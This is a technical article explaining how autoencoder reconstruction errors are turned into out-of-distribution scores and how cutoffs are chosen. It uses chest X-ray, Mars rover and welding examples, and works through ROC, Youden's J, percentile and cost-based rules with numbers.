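# Reconstruction-error thresholds for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and why the best cutoff depends on the kind of shift

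## Out-of-distribution inputs and the kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that people don't rely on the model's answers to them. One family of methods trains a second network to reconstruct familiar inputs, then flags a new input if its reconstruction error exceeds a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on the kind of unfamiliar input the system will receive. Much of the work on this problem concerns medical images, and a chest X-ray classifier can illustrate the main ideas.

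### Why a trained network needs a check on its inputs

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to report which lung conditions a frontal chest X-ray shows, and someone uploads a photograph of a hand by mistake. The network's last layer has one output for each condition and none for "this is not a chest", so it still produces a set of probabilities. *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* (2025) points out that a model still returns a prediction when the equipment has changed or when the patient has a different but related disease.

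Classifiers often give confident answers to out-of-distribution inputs. Many convert their raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and these probabilities depend only on the gaps between the raw outputs. An input unlike the training data therefore gets a confident answer whenever it produces a wide gap.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explained how the gap can grow. A ReLU, a common component of image classifiers, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into regions and behaves as a linear function inside each of them. A straight line outward from the origin passes through a finite number of regions before it enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the raw outputs drift apart at a steady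 rate, and the confidence in one class approaches certainty. The theorem covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. Hein and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far the line can go. Still, the proof is a strong reason to doubt that confidence falls off naturally with distance from the training data.

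Real image classifiers show the same behaviour. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) note in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically give a high probability to some arbitrary class from their list when a picture shows something not on it.

Shafaei and colleagues doubt that adding a "none of these" class can solve the problem in general, because it is unclear whether the class should hold every other possible image or only natural ones, no finite sample would capture its variety, and the network would have to become much more complex to learn it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a partial answer by proving that a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training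 data. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs close to the training data, such as a chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease.

Inputs should also be checked because developers measure a classifier's accuracy on held-back images of the same sort as the training images, and that figure does not measure how it performs on, say, photographs of hands. *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) describes a free chest X-ray tool that runs in a web browser and declines to process images that look too different from its training data. The reasoning is that a radiologist should not give a diagnosis on an image outside their speciality, and a network's speciality is its training distribution. Without such a check, the doctor gets no warning when the model is wrong, which *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) calls a silent failure.

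### What "in distribution" means, and what a detector is

Here, a distribution is the process that produces the images, including the hospital, its machines, its patients and how often each kind of image appears. An *in-distribution* (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from any other.

Whether an input is ID or OOD depends on the model. An X-ray of a hand is OOD for the chest classifier but would be ID for Harrison.Rad 1.5, which covers X-rays of bones and joints as well as chests (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026, *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*). A chest X-ray with pneumonia is ID if the classifier learned to recognise pneumonia, so "in distribution" does not mean healthy. Hong and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from what medical researchers usually call anomaly detection, where a model learns what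 healthy tissue looks like and the deviations it finds are the disease. They also distinguish it from measuring uncertainty, since a network can be unsure about a familiar image in which two conditions look alike.

The definition refers to where an image came from, not how it looks. Two distributions can overlap, and an image from one may be indistinguishable from an image from the other. So even an ideal detector will make mistakes on some shifts.

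The detectors considered here compute a *score* for each input, a single number that is higher for more suspect inputs, and compare it with a *cutoff*. They flag inputs that score above the cutoff and send them to a human; the rest go to the classifier. Shafaei and colleagues call the score and cutoff together a reject function. They keep it separate from the classifier, so the score can come from a different network.

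Developers can often build a score from ID images alone. To choose a cutoff, they usually compare the scores of ID images with those of OOD images collected for the purpose, called *tuning outliers*. The images that arrive after deployment may be OOD in a different way from the tuning outliers.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar X-ray

For the chest classifier, it is useful to distinguish four kinds of shift. Three come from *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which groups random noise with unrelated images. Noise should be a separate, fourth kind when the detectors work by reconstructing their inputs.

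**Unrelated images** include the photograph of a hand, pictures of animals and handwritten digits. Cao and colleagues add less obvious errors, such as an X-ray of a wrist. It has the right greyscale look and shows real bones, but none of the classifier's labels apply to it.

**Badly acquired images.** These show a chest, but a technician took or processed the picture badly, or just differently from the training images. It may be blurred or low in contrast, or it may show the chest from the side when the classifier learned only from frontal views. Frontal views also differ visibly depending on whether the beam passes from back to front or from front to back, because of the patient's position and the beam's cone shape. Cao and colleagues include chest X-rays of children in this group too. These fit only loosely, since they may have been taken correctly, and Hong and colleagues treat an unfamiliar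 group of patients as a separate cause of shift.

With an **unseen disease**, the image is a sharp, correctly taken frontal chest X-ray of the usual sort of patient, and only the condition is new. A classifier trained without any images of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, will eventually be given an X-ray that shows it. The same is true of a nodule, a small spot in the lung that may leave nearly all of the image unchanged.

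In a **random noise** image, every pixel takes a random value, unrelated to its neighbours. No real image of a patient looks like this, though a faulty sensor or a corrupted file might produce something close. Researchers like random noise because it is easy to generate.

### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

Researchers sort these cases in two ways, one of which is by what has changed. A *semantic shift* is a change in what the input shows, such as a class absent from training. A *covariate shift* is a change in how the input looks while its class stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system, for which a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has never learned about bicycles, and familiar traffic at night is a covariate shift. In medical imaging, covariate shift commonly comes from differences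 in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations, according to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between an input and its correct label stays fixed. This statistical definition is stricter than the everyday one, which only requires that inputs look different but belong to the same class. Mild blur roughly meets the strict definition, but heavy blur may not, because once it has wiped out a nodule, the image no longer contains the evidence for its label. The everyday definition is the one that matters for setting a cutoff.

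Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should cope with changes in appearance and that a detector should flag new content. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical image classification, where a model should answer only on inputs from exactly its training distribution. The cautious position is easier to defend for the chest classifier, at least until someone has measured its accuracy on blurred images. An OOD input can therefore have either kind of shift, or both.

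The other way to sort shifts is by how much has changed. *Near OOD* inputs closely resemble the training data, and *far OOD* inputs clearly do not. For a chest X-ray classifier, *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses chest X-rays with other findings as the near case and mentions natural images as the usual far case. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and an X-ray of a hand could count as either.

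The two schemes do not merge neatly into one scale running from covariate shift through new diseases (near OOD) to unrelated images (far OOD). *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), roughly follows this scale but includes a case that does not fit. Its brain-scan classifier was trained on one type of magnetic resonance image to tell healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. CT scans of the same group of people keep the same labels, so the change is a covariate shift. But CT shows brain tissue so differently that nobody should expect the classifier to work, and *OpenMIBOOD* classes these scans as near OOD, along with scans showing diseases absent from the classifier's training data.

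The kind of shift doesn't determine its size, so a semantic shift can be visually small, as with the nodule, and a covariate shift can be drastic. The chest classifier's inputs can be grouped roughly as follows.

| Input to the chest X-ray classifier | What has changed | Near or far |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a hand | Content and appearance | Far |
| X-ray of a hand | Mainly content | Disputable |
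| Blurred frontal chest X-ray | Appearance | Near if the blur is mild, farther as it grows |
| Chest X-ray from the side | Appearance | Disputable |
| Frontal chest X-ray with an unseen disease | Content | Near |
| Random noise | Content and appearance | Far |

Even this is too coarse for some purposes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) stresses the differences within a single type of shift, because the risks and remedies differ. For example, blur and grain are both covariate shifts, but blur removes fine detail from an X-ray while grain adds it.

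### What an autoencoder learns

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code alone. After each batch of training images, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the copies closer to the originals. The images don't need labels. For the chest classifier, the autoencoder would train on the same chest X-rays, without any OOD images.

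If the code had room for every pixel, the network could learn to copy any picture, including those of hands, and the quality of the copy would reveal nothing about where the picture came from. A narrow code prevents this by forcing the network to discard most of the information. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 brightness values, while the code might contain a few hundred.

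Frontal chest X-rays have a lot in common: a spine down the middle, a dark lung on either side, and ribs at fairly regular intervals. The decoder can store these shared features in its weights and reproduce them without any information from the code. The code then only has to record how one chest differs from another, perhaps in the width of the heart, the height of the diaphragm or the overall exposure. Nobody chooses these quantities, and the ones a real network learns are rarely so easy to name. A short code is enough because the network has become specialised for chest X-rays.

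Those expectations are wrong for a photograph of a hand. The code has numbers for the things that vary between chests but none for the position of five fingers, so the fingers come out smeared or missing. DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, the documentation of a software library for such checks, likewise explains that the network lacks the learned features needed to describe the anomaly. Cohen and colleagues trained Chester's autoencoder with an additional network that pushes the copies to look like chest X-rays, so the places where copy and original differ mark the parts of the image that do not look like a chest. The autoencoder also copies random noise badly, because no pixel in it helps to predict the next. A short code could not hold such a picture even if the network had trained on noise.

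The *reconstruction error* is how much an image differs from its copy, and it can serve directly as the detector's score. This assumes that the model will copy unfamiliar images badly. The assumption is reasonable but false for some images, because training rewards good copies of chest X-rays and does not penalise good copies of anything else.

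## How a reconstruction error becomes an anomaly score

### The procedure

To build a detector, developers first train an encoder, g, and a decoder, h, only on in-distribution (ID) data. *DOODLER* (Kent, 2021) uses the same training data as the model that the detector will protect, so that an input unfamiliar to one should be unfamiliar to the other.

A new input x then has the code g(x) and the copy x̂ = h(g(x)). The usual score is the mean squared error between the input and its copy:

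s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here n is the number of values in the input, which for a greyscale image is the number of pixels, and the sum runs over all of them. The detector flags x if s(x) > τ, where τ is the cutoff.

The procedure works on any list of numbers. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), for example, compresses 38 measurements of a system's activity into six numbers. Developers can also use a diffusion model in place of the autoencoder, or reconstruct a classifier's internal activations instead of its input, but the score still measures the difference between the original and its reconstruction.

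### An example with two numbers

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and all normal inputs lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), as in an example from Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. The two numbers are always equal, so a code of one number is enough. A simple autoencoder for these data takes the average of the two numbers as the code and writes it out twice as the copy:

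g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, h(z) = (z, z)

This model copies every normal input perfectly. The point (1, 0) has an average of 0.5, so the model rebuilds it as (0.5, 0.5). Both numbers are off by 0.5, so both squared differences are 0.25 and the score is 0.25. The model rebuilds (3, 3) exactly, so that point scores 0. With a cutoff of 0.1, the detector flags (1, 0) and accepts (3, 3).

The model projects each point onto the line, so it reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), the closest point on the line. The score is the squared distance to the line divided by the number of coordinates, which equals (x₁ − x₂)²/4. It depends only on distance from the surface the model has learned, here a line, and not on position along that surface. The point (101, 100) therefore scores 0.25, just like (1, 0). This means an OOD input can have a low error. For example, (3, 3) would score 0 even if all the training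 data lay between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Larger linear autoencoders work the same way. If training fully succeeds on data centred on zero, a linear network with d numbers in its code projects inputs onto the d-dimensional flat surface that best fits the training data. Image autoencoders are nonlinear, so their surface is curved. It consists of everything the decoder can produce, so the reconstruction error can't be smaller than the input's distance to the surface. The error can be larger, because a nonlinear encoder may not find the closest point.

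### Squared, absolute and other errors

Absolute error uses the size of each difference instead of its square, which can change how images rank. For example, suppose two images have 100 pixels each, with brightness from 0 to 1. The copy of the first is off by 0.1 at every pixel, while the copy of the second is perfect except for one pixel that is off by 1. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but their mean absolute errors are 0.1 and 0.01. Compared with absolute error, squared error gives more weight to a few large mistakes and less to many small ones.

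Cross-entropy treats brightness as a probability and gives each pixel the score −x log x̂ − (1 − x) log(1 − x̂). It suits images whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On grey images, a perfectly copied mid-grey pixel scores 0.69, the same as a white pixel copied as mid-grey, so the total depends partly on how grey the image is. *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model* (2023) used squared error for flight data rescaled to a mean of zero and cross-entropy for other data.

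The best measure depends on the anomaly. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) compares several measures on seven medical datasets, using the same autoencoder design. The training images are free of the disease being tested for, so the disease counts as OOD. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, where 50% is no better than guessing. Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, reached 80.9% on chest X-rays with cloudy areas in the lungs, against 67.5% for squared error. But on retinal photographs with glaucoma, it reached only 67.6%, against 79.0% for squared error.

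In that comparison, each network was trained on the same measure that was later used as its anomaly score, so the differences may come from the training loss or from the score. The two measures can differ. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) trained an autoencoder mainly on structural similarity and used squared error as the score.

### The average or the worst region

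Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small anomaly. Suppose a nodule covers 400 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a chest X-ray, and the reconstruction is off by 0.3 at each of them. The nodule adds only about 0.0007 to the mean squared error, which may be less than the normal variation between healthy chests. Developers can instead divide the image into 64 equal blocks and use the highest block average as the score. If the nodule falls inside one block, it adds about 0.046 to that block's average.

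In *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals*, Zeleny and Gawron (2026) tested an autoencoder on vibrations from a machine that cuts metal with a toothed tool. They turned the vibrations of each stroke into an image with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. A brief fault shows up as a narrow vertical mark, so they cut the image into five vertical strips and scored each stroke by the highest mean absolute error among the strips. This caught 91% of the anomalous strokes in the test data. Averaging over the whole image caught 36% with absolute error and 50% with squared error.

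The improvement came with false alarms. About one in eleven flags from the worst strip was wrong, while whole-image squared error produced no false alarms. These figures are rough because the 45 anomalous strokes had to be split between choosing the cutoff and testing it. On data from a second machining process, the worst strip had no consistent advantage. Scoring by the worst region makes sense when developers expect small or brief anomalies, but a single badly reconstructed patch is enough to flag a normal input.

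### How wide the code should be

The code has to be narrow enough to stop the autoencoder from copying everything, but a very narrow code also spoils the copies of normal inputs. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023) compares code sizes for detecting manufacturing defects. With a code of 128 numbers, the autoencoder copied both normal and defective samples well. With a code of 2 it copied neither well, and a code of 16 separated them best.

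Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, explain the trade-off in terms of information. Ideally, the code holds all the information needed to describe a normal image and none about a lesion. Training encourages only the first, and narrowing the code is a simple way to bring about the second. They tried eight widths on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and some of the resulting AUROCs were:

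| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays with cloudy areas | Brain scans with tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 36.6% |

A width of four numbers worked best for the X-rays and 32 for the brain scans. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety among healthy brain scans. At a width of one, the brain-scan result was worse than chance because the tumour images tended to have lower errors than the healthy ones.

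Cai and colleagues needed abnormal images to find the best width, which they acknowledge is undesirable. They could not have chosen it from errors on normal images alone, because those errors generally fall as the code widens, even when detection gets worse. Some designs avoid this choice. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) limits the range of the code's values, and widening the code beyond a certain point neither helped nor hurt detection.

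### What a variational autoencoder changes

An ordinary encoder maps each input to a single code, while the encoder of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the code. During training, the network samples a code from the distribution these define and decodes it, so the decoder has to reconstruct the input well from a range of similar codes.

The training loss also gains a second term:

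loss = reconstruction error + λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the code's distribution is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one number in the code, with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. The random draws blur small differences between codes. Spreading the codes far apart or shrinking the variance would avoid the blur, but the penalty discourages both. A VAE therefore limits how much information the code carries without shortening the code. The weight λ controls how tight this limit is, and the aeronautics study found that good detection depends on tuning λ carefully.

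The score can stay the same for a VAE, and *MedIAnomaly* uses squared error alone. Developers usually decode the mean code when scoring, because a random draw would give the same image a slightly different score each time. The KL divergence of an input's code can serve as a second score, as *Triggering Dark Showers with Conditional Dual Auto-Encoders* (2023) describes for particle-physics data. This divergence can be high for an input whose code is far from the usual ones, even if the reconstruction is good.

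In practice, the gain from a VAE may be small. With 16 numbers in the code, Cai and colleagues' VAE had an AUROC of 67.9% on the chest X-rays in the table, against 67.5% for the plain autoencoder. On the brain scans, the VAE did slightly worse, at 85.3% against 85.9%. A plain autoencoder with the best code width beat the VAE on all four of their datasets, but that comparison was uneven, because they used the test results to choose the autoencoder's width and left the VAE's at 16.

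### Why the cutoff needs held-out data

Training reduces the reconstruction error on the training images, so they end up with lower errors than new images from the same distribution. Cai and colleagues saw this on chest X-rays, where errors were lowest on normal training images, higher on normal test images, and highest on abnormal images.

A cutoff based on training errors is therefore too low. Suppose the errors on training images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002. A developer who wants a false positive rate of 5% sets the cutoff at 0.0133, since 95% of the training errors are below that value. If new ID images have a mean error of 0.012 and the same standard deviation, the detector will wrongly flag about 26% of them.

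The remedy is to keep some ID data out of training and use their errors to set the cutoff. These data should also be independent of the training data, so X-rays of one patient should not appear in both sets. Many developers set the cutoff from the training data instead. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the training errors, the value that 95% of them fall below. The DataEval software library has a function that trains the model and sets the cutoff from the same data, also at the 95th percentile by default.

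A cutoff also applies only to the trained model and score it was set for. In the two-number example, the point (1, 0) has a mean squared error of 0.25, a mean absolute error of 0.5 and a summed absolute error of 1. A cutoff of 0.3 would flag the point under either absolute error but not under mean squared error.

Retraining can change the errors even if the data and the loss stay the same, because training starts from random weights. When Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, the random start affected which regions of unfamiliar inputs had low errors. In some runs, one of these regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) reports training five models at each code width, and the results for conventional autoencoders varied more as the code widened. Developers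 can keep the same rule for choosing a cutoff, such as a percentile, but they need to recompute the cutoff for every new model.

### The Curiosity rover

*Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (Sabzehi and Rollins, 2024) applied the method to NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. After each drive, engineers have limited time to check the rover's data for signs of trouble. The detector, CAIDDA, was meant to point them to moments they might otherwise miss.

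The six wheel motors, the suspension and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation provided 28 input signals. Sabzehi and Rollins calculated another 18, such as each motor's power and how far its current was from the average of all six. They cut the signals into four-second windows, starting a new one every second, and summarised each signal in a window with seven statistics, including its mean, maximum and standard deviation. This gave 322 numbers per window, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The training data contained 521,673 windows from straight drives over 3,815 Martian days.

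The autoencoder compressed the 322 numbers to 143. Sabzehi and Rollins trained it on mean squared error but scored inputs with the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences between the input and its reconstruction. They set the cutoff at the 99.9th percentile of the training errors to limit how many windows they would have to investigate. They also set aside a random 20% of the windows to check for overfitting and found none. That check was weak because neighbouring windows share three seconds of data, so most of the windows set aside had near-duplicates in the training set.

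They then simulated a deployment on 850 metres of later driving, and the detector flagged six windows. They examined each one using the rover's data and a simulation of its movements. In five, the rover had dropped off a rock and its suspension was oscillating, and the sixth was a false alarm. Acceleration contributed most to the reconstruction error in all six.

Sabzehi and Rollins had already noticed this bias in early tests, so they also trained a second model without the acceleration data, leaving 301 inputs. It flagged 22 windows:

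| What the engineers found | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| A wheel lifting off the ground or coming back down | 8 |
| A surge of current during a routine motor calibration | 6 |
| Wheels slipping heavily, by 79% to 89% | 5 |
| A wheel struggling against a rock | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 2 |

The first model's flagged windows had errors between 10.3 and 32.5, and the second model's had errors between 4.50 and 8.04. A cutoff of 10 would have flagged all six of the first model's windows and none of the second's.

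Most of the flags marked real, unusual events, some of which engineers find hard to spot. None of the events endangered the rover, and the calibrations were planned, so a high score was a reason to inspect a window, not evidence of a fault. The second model caught every calibration surge in the test period. The miss rate for other events is unknown because Sabzehi and Rollins investigated only the windows above the cutoff.

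## Choosing a cutoff with an ROC curve

To count a detector's misses as well as its false alarms, developers need a test set of inputs labeled as ID or OOD. They can then count both kinds of error at each possible cutoff and use a rule to choose one of the cutoffs.

### Two error rates from twenty inputs

Suppose an autoencoder gives these reconstruction errors on ten held-out ID inputs and ten OOD inputs:

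- ID: 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 11, 14
- OOD: 7, 10, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25

The OOD errors are mostly higher, but the two groups overlap, so every cutoff misclassifies some inputs. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that it flags. With a cutoff of 9, the detector flags every OOD input except the one with an error of 7, for a TPR of 0.9. It also flags the ID inputs with errors of 11 and 14, for an FPR of 0.2.

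| Cutoff τ | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.5 |

Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases misses. The TPR is often called "recall" or "sensitivity". The share of OOD inputs missed, 1 − TPR, is the false negative rate (FNR).

### The curve and the area under it

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the TPR against the FPR for every cutoff. For the twenty inputs, the curve starts at (0, 0), because a cutoff above 25 flags nothing. The curve rises by 0.1 each time the cutoff drops below an OOD error and moves right by 0.1 each time it drops below an ID error. One OOD input and one ID input both have an error of 7, so the curve moves diagonally there. It ends at (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. A detector with random scores would, on average, follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1,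 1).

The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the share of pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input has the higher error, with ties counted as half. The ten OOD and ten ID inputs form 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. The OOD input with an error of 7 has a higher error than four ID inputs and ties with a fifth, so it adds 4.5. The two OOD inputs at 10 are each higher than eight ID inputs, and those at 12 and 13 are each higher than nine. The other five are higher than all ten. The total is 4.5 + 16 + 18 + 50 = 88.5, so the AUROC is 88.5/100 = 0.885.

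The area and the pair count agree because the plot divides into 100 small squares, one for each pair. A square lies under the curve if the OOD error is higher than the ID error, because the falling cutoff then reaches the OOD error first. The tie at 7 cuts one square in half. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives the pair count as a formula, along with a stricter version that counts ties as zero, which gives 0.88 here. The two versions can differ greatly for a detector that assigns the same score to many inputs.

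The AUROC became the main measure in OOD detection after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used it to compare detectors without choosing cutoffs. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested a rough grading, which they called debatable, with 80% to 90% as good and anything higher as excellent. The detector in the example would count as good, but its AUROC doesn't determine where to put the cutoff.

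### What the common rules choose

The usual rules give very different detectors when applied to the twenty errors. When several cutoffs have the same two rates, the table shows the lowest one.

| Rule | Cutoff | FPR | TPR | Needs OOD data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's J, or highest balanced accuracy | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| TPR of at least 95% | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| FPR of at most 10% | 11 | 0.1 | 0.7 | No |
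| Mean ID error plus 2.5 standard deviations | 14.9 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Least expected cost, if 1% of inputs are OOD and both mistakes cost the same | 14 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

All five cutoffs are points on one ROC curve, and developers can get a better curve only by changing the score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best possible score, which is an input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score achieves a higher TPR at any given FPR. The same score is best whether developers limit one kind of mistake or weigh the two against each other, because that choice affects only the cutoff. Reconstruction error is at best a stand-in for this ratio, because the autoencoder isn't trained on OOD inputs.

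### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

*Youden's J* is TPR − FPR, the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. In the example, J is 0.4 at a cutoff of 6, 0.7 at 9, 0.6 at 11 and 0.5 at 14, so maximizing J gives a cutoff of 9. Any cutoff from 9 up to just below 10 gives the same J.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of OOD inputs flagged and the share of ID inputs accepted:

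balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 = (1 + J)/2

Balanced accuracy rises and falls with J, so maximising either one gives the same cutoff. Here the best balanced accuracy is 0.85. Ordinary accuracy is a poor target when one group is much larger than the other. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses autoencoders to find attacks on the networks that control electrical substations. About 93% of the traffic in its data is normal, so a detector that flagged nothing would be about 93% accurate. The paper chooses cutoffs that maximise J on a validation set, but recommends that operators recalibrate them on a sample of their own normal traffic.

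Calculating Youden's J requires examples of inputs the detector should flag, and developers who have none sometimes substitute something else. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) studied arc welding, using a network that predicts whether a weld is satisfactory from current and voltage. They trained it on overlap joints, in which one metal sheet lies on another, and tested it on T-joints, in which the sheets meet at a right angle. Heat spreads differently in a T-joint, and the electrical signals change with it. The detector was meant to show when the network needed retraining, which matters because labelling new welds requires cutting them open.

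Hahn and colleagues chose the cutoff that maximised J on an ROC curve from 4,676 validation samples. All of these came from overlap joints, so there were no OOD welds to compare with ID ones. They instead compared the samples the network classified correctly with those it got wrong, and treated the wrong ones as potentially OOD. The "TPR" on this curve is the share of the network's mistakes that the detector flags. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. Using mistakes in place of OOD inputs is particularly doubtful here because the network's accuracy was only 65%, so many of its mistakes must have been on familiar welds.

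The detector was still useful in a simulation of changing production. Hahn and colleagues presented 53 batches of welds in sequence and retrained the network only on the 17 occasions when the detector raised an alarm. This cut the labelling by 68%, and the network performed about as well as one retrained on every batch. The detector's score was the network's error in predicting each step of the signal from the steps before it. On a measure Hahn and colleagues devised, which is higher when predictions are good on ID data and poor on OOD data, this score reached 0.35 and reconstruction error reached 0.28. The results varied by 0.07 to 0.08 between training runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

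### Fixing one of the two rates

Developers who know what FPR they can tolerate can set the cutoff using only ID data. To limit the FPR to 10%, they put the cutoff at the 90th percentile of the ID errors. In the example, this is 11, and one of the ten ID errors exceeds it. They would then need OOD data only to measure the share of OOD inputs the detector catches at that cutoff, which is 70% here.

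Ten ID inputs are too few for a stricter limit. The measured FPR can only be a multiple of 0.1, so keeping it at or below 5% requires an FPR of zero and a cutoff of 14. Software that interpolates between values may put the 95th percentile at 12.65, which still flags one of the ten ID inputs. Even if the FPR on the test set is zero, false alarms can occur later, because a new ID input has about a one-in-eleven chance of having a higher error than all ten.

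Another common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean ID error. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) gives 2.5 as an example for detecting faults in sensor data. The ID errors in the example have a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 2.82, so the cutoff would be 14.9. If ID errors followed a bell curve, this rule would wrongly flag about 0.6% of them. But reconstruction errors can have a long upper tail, which may make the real FPR higher, so a percentile is a safer way to aim for a particular rate.

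The number of standard deviations to use also depends on what the flags are for. *J-PLUS* (2026) describes a search for unusual objects in a sky survey. The search used a cutoff of one standard deviation, instead of the more typical two or three, to avoid missing interesting objects. If the errors followed a bell curve, a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean would flag 16% of ordinary objects, which is acceptable if astronomers can examine the candidates afterwards.

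A percentile rule can make use of OOD data without appearing to. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of a research reactor, the candidate cutoffs run from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the normal errors. The final one is the candidate with the highest F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

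Computing either quantity requires abnormal examples, so the chosen percentile depends on which anomalies are in the test set. F1 also depends on how many there are. For the twenty errors, F1 is highest at a cutoff of 9, where it is 0.86. If 1% of inputs were OOD and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, F1 would fall to 0.08 at a cutoff of 9 and would be 0.67 at a cutoff of 14.

Fixing the TPR instead makes sense when misses are the main worry. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the cutoff as high as possible while still catching 95% of anomalous inputs, and measures the false alarms. This rule is sensitive to the few OOD inputs that are hardest to detect. In the example, a TPR of 90% allows a cutoff of 9 and an FPR of 0.2. A TPR of 95% requires catching all ten OOD inputs, so the cutoff has to fall to 6 to catch the last one, which has an error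 of 7. This triples the FPR to 0.6.

### Weighing the costs

None of the rules so far takes account of how often OOD inputs arrive or how much each mistake matters. The expected cost per input does:

expected cost = (1 − π) × c_FP × FPR + π × c_FN × (1 − TPR)

Here π is the share of incoming inputs that are OOD, c_FP is the loss from a false alarm, and c_FN the loss from a miss. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and both losses are 1. At a cutoff of 9, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.199. At 14 it is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, about forty times lower, even though the detector misses half the OOD inputs. Flagging nothing would give an expected loss of 0.01, so the cutoff of 9 is far worse than having no detector.

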